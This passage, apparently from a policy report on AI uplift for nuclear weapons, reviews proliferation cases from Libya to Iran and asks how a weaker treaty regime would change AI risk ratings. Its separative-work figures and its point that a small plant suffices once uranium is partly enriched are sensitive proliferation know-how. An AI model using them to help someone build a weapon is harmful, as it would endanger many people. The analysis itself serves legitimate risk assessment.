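Japan would probably have nuclear weapons by now if the difficulty of making fissile material were the only barrier. With only the treaty and its inspectors in the way, Libya could have built them during the two decades it had. Neither country built a bomb, whereas North Korea and Pakistan, which went long enough without either barrier, both did. The simplest reading is that one working barrier is enough, but several of these cases could arguably be classified differently, and each has at least one other explanation.

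### Libya and the Khan network

Libya had a safeguards agreement from 1980 and broke it repeatedly until 2003. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) describes how Libya imported uranium and enrichment equipment without telling inspectors. A foreign expert helped Libyan technicians work on centrifuges from the early 1980s until 1992, but Libya said they never got one running.

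A. Q. Khan offered to sell Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984. The Libyan official who met him thought it would demand too much of the country's resources and technical ability, and Libya declined. It made a deal with Khan's network a few years later, then decided that the information it received wasn't worth the price.

In 1997 the network delivered 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for another 200. Libya took until October 2000 to successfully test a single machine. It then ordered 5,000 of a more advanced model and later raised the order to 10,000. Parts began arriving in large quantities in December 2002, but the rotating parts never came. When Libya renounced its weapons programme a year later, it had no working enrichment plant and said it had never enriched any uranium. The network had also supplied documents on weapon design, but the IAEA concluded that Libya couldn't design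 or manufacture the components.

Libya's case looks like strong evidence for the physical barrier, the scarcity of fissile material. Inspectors missed the programme for years, and its procurement network used suppliers in 13 countries despite export controls, but Libya still lacked the fissile material for a bomb. It had plenty of documents, so information alone was not enough.

However, the controls didn't fail completely. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, writes that American and British intelligence agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping equipment to Libya. They had penetrated the network well enough to follow parts from the factory to a ship, the BBC China, which they intercepted in 2003. Perhaps the missing parts would have arrived in 2004 if nobody had been watching. In that case, Libya could belong in the top row of the table,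 at least for the last few years of its program.

A different explanation is that Libya was unusually bad at running a nuclear weapons programme. The arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis said in the Los Angeles Times' *Details told of Libya’s nuclear bid* that the Libyans "didn't seem very competent at this". Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who studied the Libyan and Iraqi programmes through archives and interviews, argues that Muammar Gaddafi dismantled his country's state institutions to keep power for himself. CISAC's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, a summary of her work from a Stanford research centre, calls his attempt to create a "stateless state" particularly damaging.

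Bad management still counts as a physical barrier here, but unlike the properties of uranium, it varies from country to country. A better-run government buying the same equipment might have had a working plant by 2003.

Much of this account also comes from Libya itself. The IAEA describes many of Libya's statements as "not inconsistent" with its findings, a phrase it uses when it has no credible evidence against a claim but too little information to confirm it. Libya kept few records of some of the work, and the agency couldn't fully reconstruct it.

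### Iraq before 1991

Iraq's programme is less clear-cut. Iraq accepted IAEA inspections in the 1980s while running an extensive secret weapons programme, which the safeguards system largely missed, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. It had still produced no highly enriched uranium by the time of the Gulf War. The case therefore belongs with Libya's, since inspections failed but producing the material remained too hard.

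It is uncertain how long Iraq would have stayed in this category. The Wilson Center's *Unclear Physics*, an announcement of a talk by Braut-Hegghammer, says that Iraq "almost managed it" and Libya "did not come close". War and the inspections that followed ended Iraq's programme before it could either succeed or collapse. Technical difficulty had delayed the programme but may not have stopped it, and with a few more years Iraq could have ended up in the same category as North Korea.

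Braut-Hegghammer adds a reason that has little to do with either barrier. According to the Vienna research centre VCDNP, she argues that neither Saddam Hussein nor Gaddafi made the bomb his top priority. If she is right, neither case shows how far a fully committed government could get.

### Japan's plutonium

Japan had 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2025, according to the *Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026) from the government's Office for Atomic Energy Policy. About 9.9 tonnes, more than 1,200 significant quantities, was in Japan. The other 34.5 tonnes was in Britain and France, where Japanese power companies had sent spent fuel for reprocessing.

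Japan has also developed its own centrifuges, so the difficulty of getting fissile material probably isn't what keeps it from building weapons. The material in Japan is mostly powder and reactor fuel, which would need further processing, but Japan presumably has the industry to do that.

The accounts of this plutonium are very detailed. At the reprocessing plants, which hold about 3.8 tonnes, the 2025 stocktaking measured 3.2 kg less than the records showed. The difference is less than 0.1% of the total and less than half a significant quantity. According to the report, such gaps can come from measurement errors or from plutonium sticking to the equipment. In June 2026 the IAEA concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material had remained in peaceful use.

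The controls held, but they may have had very little to prevent. Montgomery lists Japan among the countries that only explored the idea of a weapon, apparently because they had no clear motive to go further. The United States has promised to protect Japan, and Japanese law restricts nuclear energy to peaceful purposes. If Japan's government doesn't want a bomb, inspectors will find nothing wrong, whether their inspections are good or bad.

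We could separate the effect of Japan's alliance with the United States from that of inspections only if Japan lost one and kept the other, which has not happened. Even then, more than three-quarters of its plutonium would be abroad, out of reach of a Japanese government that decided to build weapons.

### North Korea's way out of the treaty

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and began operating a small reactor at Yongbyon in 1986, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in 1992. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) covers the later history.

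Inspectors soon found that the plutonium and waste North Korea had declared didn't match their own analysis, which suggested that the country had more plutonium than it admitted. They asked to see two sites that seemed to store nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and refused again when the IAEA invoked its right to a special inspection. In April 1993 the IAEA's board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the UN Security Council, which called on the country to comply.

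North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the treaty, but suspended the decision that June. In 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its Yongbyon reactor in a way that prevented inspectors from working out the reactor's history. That October, in the Agreed Framework with the United States, North Korea agreed to freeze the reactor and the reprocessing plant in return for a promise of new power reactors. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to check the freeze.

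The deal broke down in late 2002, after the United States said North Korea had admitted to a secret enrichment programme. North Korea began cutting the agency's seals on 22 December and ordered the inspectors out five days later. On 10 January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the NPT, as the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities* reported. It tested a nuclear device in 2006.

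The inspectors noticed the problem within months of starting work, but nobody made North Korea fix it. The freeze seems to have been useful while it lasted. North Korea already knew how to make plutonium, yet the frozen plants stood idle for eight years, and the first nuclear test came less than four years after the inspectors left. This is some evidence that controls can hold back a government that has the means to make a weapon.

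The evidence is weaker because we don't know how much plutonium North Korea had separated before 1992. If it already had enough for a bomb, the freeze may have mattered less than it appears from the dates, and money, engineering problems or fear of a war may explain the wait. Engineering problems could account for some of the twenty years between the reactor's start and the test in any case.

A third possibility is that North Korea's leaders wanted a bomb badly enough to get one under almost any arrangement. On that view, they left the treaty because they had decided to build weapons, and a stricter treaty would have made them leave sooner.

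North Korea's nuclear programme is still growing. In August 2026 the IAEA identified a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon from satellite images and North Korean press photographs, according to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026). The Star's *New nuclear facilities emerge* (2026) adds that the agency saw signs that an enrichment facility in an annex at Kangson, near the capital, had started up in January. The agency can still observe the programme from a distance but can't count its nuclear material.

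### Pakistan outside the treaty

Pakistan never joined the NPT, so it did not violate the treaty by building nuclear weapons. Supplier countries' export controls were the main institutional obstacle, and A. Q. Khan's purchasing network evaded many of them.

Developing a working centrifuge was still hard for Pakistan. Montgomery points out that the European owners of the design Khan stole had already abandoned it. He cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan's eventual design took six years, roughly three times as long as a typical independent programme. The enrichment programme also competed with a separate plutonium programme, and hardly anyone supervised Khan.

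Pakistan built nuclear weapons even though it was poor, chose a machine as difficult as the gas centrifuge and ran the project badly. Its success is evidence against the view that physical difficulty would stop most governments. Libya had similar problems and bought centrifuges from A. Q. Khan, who had helped build Pakistan's, but it never produced a weapon. The obvious difference is motive, since Pakistan had fought several wars with India, which tested a nuclear device in 1974.

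Motive also makes it hard to say how much the NPT would have changed, because a government that intends to build nuclear weapons has a good reason not to sign. Pakistan's fear of India could explain both its refusal to join and its bomb. Comparing how many members and non-members have weapons therefore exaggerates the effect of membership.

South Africa also built its weapons outside the treaty, but it then dismantled them and joined in 1991. Montgomery describes it as the only state to have truly possessed nuclear weapons and given them up. The government gave them up because it no longer thought it needed them, though its scientists still knew how to make them and uranium was no harder to enrich than before.

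### Thefts after the Soviet collapse

The breakup of the Soviet Union in 1991 weakened the protection of the world's largest stock of fissile material. The state that had guarded it was gone, and its successors had trouble paying the people who worked at nuclear sites. Enriching uranium was as hard as before, but thieves didn't need to do it because the material already existed.

Some highly enriched uranium did go missing. Police seized nearly 3 kg in St Petersburg in March 1994 and about 2.7 kg in Prague that December. Each seizure held roughly a tenth of the IAEA's significant quantity for uranium-235. Neither amount would normally be considered enough for a bomb, but both were large enough to suggest that someone could have taken more.

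The IAEA keeps a database of incidents in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside official control. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that the database recorded 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, of which 359, or nearly 8%, were probably linked to trafficking or malicious use. AIP's print version of the article adds that only about 14% of incidents involved nuclear material, and that such incidents have declined over the long term.

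Cases involving material for a weapon are much rarer still. Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019* cites 290 incidents of trafficking or malicious use up to that point, of which 12 involved enriched uranium and two involved plutonium. Those 14 are about 5% of the 290 and 0.4% of all incidents in the database at the time.

The IAEA calls most trafficking "amateur" or opportunistic, according to BusinessLIVE's *Trafficking of radioactive material limited, IAEA data shows* (2024), and said that year that no well-organised case had occurred for almost a decade. Profit was the motive in almost 86% of the cases linked to trafficking or malicious use.

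These thefts are the most direct evidence that guards matter, because material leaked when custody weakened, though no one's ability to produce it had changed. Yet no group is known to have built a weapon from it, so the thieves are the exception in the bottom right-hand box of the table. Perhaps enough guards stayed at their posts, and police caught the thieves who got past them. It is equally possible that amateurs stole small amounts hoping to find a rich buyer when hardly any existed, in which case low demand for bombs protected us as much as the police did.

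### Few cases and a patchy record

Five countries and a series of thefts are limited evidence for a theory, and reclassifying one case can change the result. If we count Libya as a case where controls held, because intelligence agencies stopped it, then Iraq is the only country left as evidence that difficulty is enough when controls fail, and Iraq was fairly close to succeeding.

The record also omits programmes that nobody detected, and Kemp argues that a secret centrifuge programme is enormously difficult to detect. If some governments secretly tried and gave up, producing fissile material is harder than the known cases suggest, but if others built small plants and kept them hidden, it is easier and inspections are less effective. We can't tell which group is larger.

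Thefts have the same problem. States report to the IAEA's database voluntarily, and 145 of them take part, according to the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). The 14 known cases of trafficking in enriched uranium and plutonium up to 2019 would imply 28 in total if the authorities discovered and reported half of them, and 140 if they discovered and reported one in ten. A thief who never tried to sell, or who found a real buyer, would be less likely to appear in the figures than one who offered uranium to an undercover police officer.

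None of these cases involved AI, and experts disagree about how far they apply to it. Montgomery expects new technologies, including AI, to have little net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons, because the countries that most need outside help tend to be the least able to use it. Khan's customers are his main example. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* responds that AI, unlike centrifuge parts, is a general-purpose commercial product, so a country would probably already have people who know how to use it, and they might learn from it some of the practical skill that Khan's documents lacked. Libya's technicians spent three years getting one purchased centrifuge to work, and we can't tell from the historical record how long they would have needed with help from a good AI system.

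## If the treaty and its inspections weakened

IAEA inspectors have been unable to check most of Iran's nuclear material since June 2025, and Iranian politicians now openly discuss leaving the NPT. If AI developers rate nuclear uplift low because of the treaty system, they need to know how much a weaker system should change the rating.

"Weakening" can mean at least four things, and they don't affect the same part of the calculation:

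| What weakens | Factor that changes | Who it mainly affects | Absolute AI uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors lose access | Chance of not being stopped | States | Rises, except for help with hiding a programme |
| A state leaves the treaty | Chance of not being stopped | The state that leaves | Rises or falls, depending on how others react |
| Suppliers stop coordinating exports | Chance of obtaining material | States that need foreign parts | Rises or falls, depending on what AI is used for |
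| Governments stop expecting others to abstain | Number of attempts | States with worrying neighbours | Same per attempt, larger in total |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 governments try to build a bomb. Fifty obtain fissile material, 40 of those build a device, and other governments stop 30 of the 40 in time, so ten end up with a weapon. If 60 obtain material with AI and the later chances stay the same, 48 build a device and 12 end up with a weapon, an absolute uplift of 2 percentage points.

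### Inspectors lose access

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped inspecting when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors for their safety. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. An agreement signed in Cairo in September set out how inspections could resume, but Iran declared it terminated on 20 November. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

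The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, and the agency had verified all but 8 kg of this. By June 2026 the agency could no longer give the size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium. According to a September 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the 440.9 kg would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The agency believes more than 200 kg remains at one site.

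Little had changed by November. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* describes an IAEA report of 13 November 2026 in which the agency still couldn't rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power station but none of the other facilities. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief said the agency couldn't demand access to the bombed sites unless it first condemned the attacks, according to JNS's *Iran*.

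Inspectors had lost some of their access years earlier. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and inspectors lost access to the workshops that make and test centrifuges. The IAEA therefore can't say how many centrifuges Iran has. It also doesn't know the exact location of one of the four enrichment plants Iran has declared.

In the example, without inspectors, other governments might stop only half of the 40 programmes. Twenty governments would then get a weapon without AI, and 24 would get one with it. The absolute uplift would double to 4 percentage points even though the AI model was no better, while the relative uplift would still be 1.2.

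Help with concealment is the exception, since it is worth less once inspectors have gone.

The attacks that ended inspections in Iran also destroyed or badly damaged its three main enrichment plants, so Iran's case can't show the effect of losing inspections alone. Iranian officials said in 2025 that the damage had stopped the country's uranium enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Iran was therefore less likely to make more material, even though it was more likely to escape notice. But its existing stock of uranium enriched to 60% probably survived, and reaching the roughly 90% usual in weapons would take little further enrichment. A government with such a stock has already overcome much of the physical barrier.

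A lack of money could also weaken inspections, though more gradually. In August 2025 the IAEA (2025) put the cost of applying Iran's Additional Protocol and checking its commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal at €10.4 million a year. Voluntary contributions covered €4.6 million of this, and donors had pledged enough to last until the end of January 2026. These figures cover only part of the agency's work in one country, but they show how much an inspection programme can depend on contributions that governments are free to stop.

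A budget cut would reduce the chance of detection but not eliminate it. In the earlier example of the 1,000 containers, opening only 50 instead of 100 would lower the inspectors' chance of finding an empty one from about 65% to about 40%. In Iran, though, the agency mostly lacks permission to inspect, which a larger budget wouldn't provide.

### A state leaves the treaty

Article X of the NPT lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if that state judges that extraordinary events justify leaving. It must explain its reasons to the UN Security Council, but it doesn't need the Council's permission.

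Iran was still a member of the treaty in late November 2026. A bill to leave it reached Iran's parliament in March, during the war. In Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*, Ebrahim Rezaei, a spokesman for the parliament's national security committee, complained that the treaty had not protected Iran from attack by nuclear powers. He also said Iran's policy of not seeking nuclear weapons hadn't changed. If parliament passes the bill, the Guardian Council must approve it before the government can act, according to The Indian Express' *Iranian politicians push for nuclear treaty exit* (2026).

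Support for leaving the treaty has since spread beyond parliament. *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (Khatiri, 2026), from an American think tank critical of Iran's government, reports that the hardline Paydari Front called for withdrawal on 24 October, arguing that recent wars had shown that Iran needed a nuclear deterrent. On 1 November the foreign minister said that Iran remained a member and kept its commitments. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026) reports that on 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the religious body that chooses the supreme leader, asked the authorities to study withdrawal and revise the country's defence doctrine.

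However, the decision to leave the treaty isn't really parliament's. The head of its national security committee said parliament would quickly pass a law if Iran's leadership decided to withdraw, according to Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*. Politicians can threaten withdrawal for months as a bargaining tactic, so the number of speeches is a poor guide to whether it will happen.

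Most of the practical loss of inspections in Iran happened in 2025, while Iran was still a member of the treaty. If Iran left, inspectors would probably lose access to Bushehr, and the IAEA would lose its legal claim to see everything else. That claim has some value because it gives other governments grounds to object and would let inspectors return without a new treaty.

Withdrawal is also an odd choice for a government that wants to avoid attention. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, who sits on the same parliamentary committee, warned that leaving could suggest Iran was moving towards a weapon and help other countries act against it, according to Khatiri. Suppose alarm over a withdrawal led other governments to stop 36 of the 40 programmes in the example instead of 30. Four would succeed without AI and about five with it, so the absolute uplift would drop from 2 points to 0.8.

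That depends on somebody reacting, and nobody stopped North Korea after it left the treaty in 2003. The Security Council may not do much about Iran either. On 9 September 2026, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Council. Russia and China voted against and can both veto any action, so the Arms Control Association considers a response unlikely (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). If individual governments didn't act either, withdrawal would raise AI uplift much as losing inspectors would.

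### Suppliers stop coordinating exports

Export controls need most suppliers to cooperate, because a buyer refused by one country can try another. In September 2025, the UN sanctions suspended under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal came back into force after the United States and Iran failed to agree on how to restore the deal. This made it harder, at least on paper, for Iran to buy nuclear equipment.

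But the governments that would have to enforce those restrictions no longer agree. Russia and China belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and both sided with Iran in September 2026. Iran's withdrawal bill also endorses new partnerships on peaceful nuclear technology with countries such as the members of BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which both include Russia and China.

This doesn't mean either country has begun to ignore the control lists. According to Kommersant, the Kremlin doesn't want Iran to leave the treaty. If Iran did leave, suppliers still in the NPT would remain bound by its ban on unsafeguarded nuclear exports.

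If suppliers stopped coordinating, more governments would obtain fissile material, or obtain it sooner. If the number in the example rose from 50 to 80 without AI, sixteen governments would end up with a weapon instead of ten. That is clearly worse, but the effect on AI uplift is less obvious.

If AI mainly helps engineers make parts that nobody will sell them, it becomes less useful once they can buy those parts. If it then raised the number that obtain material from 80 to only 85, its absolute uplift would fall to 1 percentage point. But if AI mainly helps people get purchased machines to work, easier purchases make it more useful. An increase from 80 to 95 would give an uplift of 3 percentage points.

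Libya fits the second description better, since it had the centrifuges for three years before its technicians could run one. The successful teams Kemp describes built simple machines for themselves, which fits the first. If he is right that nearly any state could do the same, looser export controls would matter mostly to governments in a hurry, and neither effect would be very large.

### Governments stop expecting others to abstain

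Governments accept the treaty's limits partly because they expect their neighbours to accept them too. Analysts cannot measure that expectation directly, so they look for signs of it, such as whether members can still reach any agreement.

The NPT's members hold a conference about every five years to review how the treaty is working. The latest one ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as did the previous two, in 2015 and 2022. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the United States insisted on a statement that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected this and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities.

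The conference had difficulties beyond Iran. Its president, Do Hung Viet, then asked for agreement only on improving the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The next conference is due in 2031.

A failed conference doesn't cancel anyone's obligations. The treaty still had 191 members when the meeting closed (United Nations, *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, 2026), and it survived the two previous failures. In *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, Kimball (2026) argues that members still voice strong support for the treaty but do too little to follow through. The failure is therefore some evidence of distrust, but little evidence that governments are about to build weapons.

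Countries that rely on American protection may have more reason to worry. Negotiators dropped a paragraph about North Korea's weapons from the final draft, apparently because Russia objected, and Flatoff and Kimball report that this upset Japan and South Korea. Several Western European governments also had to defend nuclear sharing, in which the United States keeps some of its weapons on allies' territory. Critics raised the possibility of new sharing arrangements. Sharing doesn't give an ally its own national arsenal, and it could make the ally less likely to want one by making it feel safer.

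The attacks on Iran could push other governments toward nuclear weapons or away from them. One leader might conclude, as the Paydari Front argues, that inspections offer no protection and only a bomb does. Another might notice that Iran was attacked after it had enriched uranium far beyond what power stations need, and decide to keep enrichment well below that level. It's too early to tell which conclusion more governments will draw.

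If a weaker treaty led more governments to try to build nuclear weapons, AI could account for more weapons even if it helped each attempt no more than before. Suppose 10% of attempts succeed without AI and 12% succeed with it. AI would then account for two extra weapons if 100 governments tried, and six if 300 did. Fewer than 300 governments exist, but the round numbers keep the arithmetic simple. A developer that tests only how much its model helps someone who is already trying would not detect this increase.

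### Would the rating for states lapse?

A low rating that depends on inspection looks fragile on this evidence. The treaty and its inspections can also weaken in several ways at once, each making the others worse. In the example, if other governments stopped only half of the programmes and three times as many governments tried, AI would account for 12 extra weapons instead of two. This combined weakening has already partly happened with Iran, since the attacks ended inspections, strengthened calls for withdrawal and contributed to the conference's failure.

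The low rating would first stop being justified for states, because inspections apply to them and some already have fissile material or the plants to make it.

People who are less worried about a weaker treaty can argue that enrichment is slow and visible with or without one, and that other controls don't depend on the NPT. American and British intelligence agencies followed Libya's purchases while inspectors knew nothing about them. Countries can also monitor each other, as Brazil and Argentina did when they set up a joint inspection agency in 1991, before either had joined the NPT.

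The IAEA can also still observe some activity after its inspectors lose access. In February 2026 it reported to Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex where Iran had stored enriched uranium. But the images couldn't show what the vehicles were carrying. The agency used to know the size of the stock to within a fraction of a kilogram, and now it has to ask Iran what is in the tunnels.

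National intelligence and bilateral deals also depend partly on the inspectors. Governments compare their own intelligence with the IAEA's figures, and their deals often need someone neutral to check them. On 17 June 2026 the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that called for Iran to dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision as part of a final agreement. President Trump declared the memorandum over three weeks later, on 8 July, according to the text of an IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

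The reassuring argument is strongest for a country that would have to build an enrichment plant from nothing, although Kemp doubts that foreign intelligence agencies would spot a small one. The argument is much weaker for a country that already has highly enriched uranium, because it no longer has to produce the material, which is the slow and visible step.

Whether the rating for states should rise also depends on how much AI already helps them, because every increase in the example comes from multiplying an existing uplift. If AI adds almost nothing, as it might on either Kemp's or Hymans's account, the uplift would remain close to zero even under a weaker treaty. The weaker treaty would still make nuclear weapons more likely, but AI would contribute almost nothing to the increase.

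However, a developer that credits "mature security frameworks" for its low rating can't rely on that reply. It would have to show that its estimate would still be valid without inspectors, and the published documents don't show this.

### Small groups and the guards

For a small group, the rating would barely change, because preventing the theft of fissile material depends on guards rather than inspectors. Export lists and Article X, the treaty's withdrawal clause, matter even less, since such a group has no plant to equip and never joined the treaty.

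In the earlier example of small groups, AI added 0.01 percentage points to the chance of success. If the end of inspections led to sloppier accounting of fissile material and made theft 10% more likely to succeed, this absolute uplift would rise to 0.011 points. If guards failed and theft became ten times as likely to succeed, it would rise to 0.1 points.

Countries can keep guarding their fissile material even if the NPT fails. A government that leaves the treaty to build a bomb still has strong reasons to protect its uranium, and the convention on physical protection is a separate agreement.

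War can damage custody as well as inspection. Iran's storage sites have been bombed, and an air strike killed its supreme leader in February 2026. The IAEA says it has lost "continuity of knowledge" of the material at the affected facilities, meaning the unbroken record that let it account for the uranium without measuring everything again. Its stated concern is that the government might divert the uranium. There is no public evidence of theft, but a theft would appear first in Iran's own accounts, which inspectors can't currently check.

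Iran's new leadership was in control within days, so Iran has not repeated the Soviet collapse. But if the guards protecting its nuclear material went unpaid or deserted, the AI uplift rating for small groups should rise, even if Iran remained in the NPT.

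## If more countries could enrich uranium or separate plutonium

The physical barrier, like the treaty, can weaken. A country that builds an enrichment or reprocessing plant has overcome most of the difficulty of making fissile material, even if it only wanted fuel for power stations. Several governments and companies are now planning such plants. If they succeed, AI uplift for states might still look low, but for different reasons.

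### Latency

Nuclear latency is the technical means to make a nuclear weapon without having made one, and countries have it to different degrees. A country with good engineers but no nuclear plants has a little, while Japan has a great deal. Scholars often treat a country as latent once it can enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, because either ability lets it make fissile material.

*Almost Nuclear* (2015), by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach, uses the ability to enrich uranium or separate plutonium as its threshold. It introduced a dataset of enrichment and reprocessing plants going back to 1939. Roughly thirty countries have had one, counting laboratories and pilot plants. Only ten countries are known to have built nuclear weapons, so about two-thirds of the countries that reached the threshold are not known to have gone further.

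A country with an enrichment or reprocessing plant still has to design a bomb and make it work, and Hymans's record of failed projects suggests that a badly run government can get stuck at any stage. But the country has overcome the obstacle that developers and reviewers mention most often, which is getting fissile material.

### How much of the work is done at 5%

Fuel for most power reactors contains 3% to 5% uranium-235, and uranium for weapons usually contains about 90%. Most of the work of enriching natural uranium to 90% is already done by the time it reaches the level used in reactor fuel.

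Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. To reach 5% uranium-235, a plant removes 860 of the other atoms, leaving 140 in total. To reach 20%, it removes another 105. Going from 20% to 90% means removing only about 27 more.

The standard formula for separative work gives a more exact answer. One significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, the amount in about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. The table assumes that the plant's waste uranium contains 0.3% uranium-235 and that no uranium is lost during enrichment.

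| Starting material | Share of the work already done | SWU still needed for one significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | None | About 5,400 |
| 5% | 71% | About 1,500 |
| 10% | 83% | About 900 |
| 20% | 90% | About 500 |

Analysts often round the total to 5,000 SWU. If the plant left only 0.2% in its waste, the total would rise to about 6,300, but the shares would hardly change. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association made the same point about the 20% level in KJLH's *Democrats propose bill to strike down controversial Saudi nuclear deal*, saying that reaching it takes most of the work needed for weapons-grade uranium. (Iran's 60% material is about 98% of the way there.)

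Commercial plants are much larger. Urenco, a European enrichment company, runs one in New Mexico with a capacity of 4.3 million SWU a year, according to POWER's *America’s Only Commercial Uranium Enricher Is Privately Building a New Plant*. That is enough separative work to produce about 800 significant quantities a year from natural uranium.

A country that built a much smaller plant, to fuel just one reactor, would still have the capacity for about 25 significant quantities a year. Urenco's plant meets about a third of American demand, and the United States has 94 power reactors, so an average reactor needs roughly 137,000 SWU a year.

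These figures measure capacity and are a poor guide to readiness. To make weapons material, a plant set up for reactor fuel would have to change how it operates, and inspectors would have a good chance of noticing. But the comparison does show that any enrichment plant big enough to be useful for electricity is also big enough to be useful for weapons.

A country with a reprocessing plant has even less left to do, because separated plutonium needs no enrichment. A plant that separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year produces 1,000 significant quantities annually.

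### Saudi Arabia and South Korea

The United States has usually tried to stop other countries, including friendly ones, from getting enrichment and reprocessing technology. American companies can't sell reactors or certain nuclear materials abroad without an agreement between the two governments, called a 123 agreement after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. In the "gold standard" version, the partner gives up enrichment and reprocessing and accepts the Additional Protocol.

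The nuclear cooperation agreement that the United States and Saudi Arabia signed in July 2026 requires a two-year study of whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia would make commercial sense (Davenport 2026, *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*). If the study favours enrichment, one option is a plant that Americans build and run. If it doesn't, Saudi Arabia may reportedly pursue enrichment alone or with another partner after ten years. The United States has never supplied enrichment technology under such an agreement.

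Uranium enrichment could eventually reach 20%, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). Instead of the Additional Protocol, the two governments have agreed on their own safeguards, which seem to cover only the sites where they work together. Saudi Arabia's crown prince has also said his country would seek a nuclear weapon if Iran got one.

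Supporters of the US-Saudi nuclear deal argue that Saudi Arabia was going to buy nuclear technology anyway. Jennifer Gordon, in the Atlantic Council's *What to know about the new US-Saudi nuclear deal*, says the alternative was Russia or China, and that American involvement brings continued influence over the programme. Rafael Grossi of the IAEA considers the inspection terms satisfactory, according to WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*.

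In early December 2026 the Senate was about to vote on the agreement. It was due to take effect after 14 December unless both houses passed a resolution to stop it, which President Trump could veto. But Trump has insisted that Saudi Arabia first join the Abraham Accords and so recognise Israel, which the Saudis have long refused to do without a clear path to a Palestinian state. Even if the agreement takes effect, an enrichment plant is years away and may never be built.

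South Korea starts from a much stronger position because it already has a large nuclear industry. Its current agreement with the United States bars it from reprocessing spent fuel and from enriching uranium for military purposes. In November 2025 Washington said it supported a process that could lead to civilian enrichment and reprocessing there, and the two countries held their first talks on 2 and 3 June 2026, according to Reuters' *US, South Korea discuss nuclear cooperation in security talks*.

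Little has happened since. South Korea promised $350 billion of investment in the same deal, and delays to those projects have held up the security talks. *Seoul's deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington* (Ji, 2026) describes the talks as effectively stalled. The main obstacle to a South Korean enrichment plant is therefore a negotiation about money and trade, rather than the technical difficulty of enriching uranium.

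South Korea also wants nuclear-powered submarines, which will need a separate agreement because their fuel has a military use. Submarine fuel is awkward for inspectors because comprehensive safeguards agreements let a state remove material from ordinary inspection for a military purpose other than explosives, provided it first makes arrangements with the IAEA. South Korea plans to use low enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment before it could be used in a weapon.

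### Stronger fuel and a laser plant

Reactor companies increasingly want uranium enriched above the usual 5%. Uranium enriched to between 5% and 10%, which the industry calls LEU+, lets existing reactors run longer between refuelling stops. Some new reactor designs need uranium enriched to between 10% and 20%, which the industry calls HALEU.

Urenco's New Mexico plant recently produced its first cylinder of LEU+, which the company calls the first commercial production in the Western world (World Nuclear News, *Urenco USA marks first commercial LEU+ production*, 2026). Centrus, an American competitor, has made more than 1,900 kg of HALEU under a government contract. It plans to build capacity for 12 tonnes a year and expects the first new machines to start by 2029, as it announced in *Centrus Signs Contract with Department of Energy for $900 Million Award* (2026).

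HALEU poses little proliferation risk while it stays in the United States, which already has nuclear weapons, but the risk would grow if American companies exported reactors that run on it. A buyer would still need an enrichment plant to turn the fuel into weapons material. Because up to 90% of the enrichment work would already be done, a small or secret plant could be enough, with about a tenth of the capacity otherwise needed.

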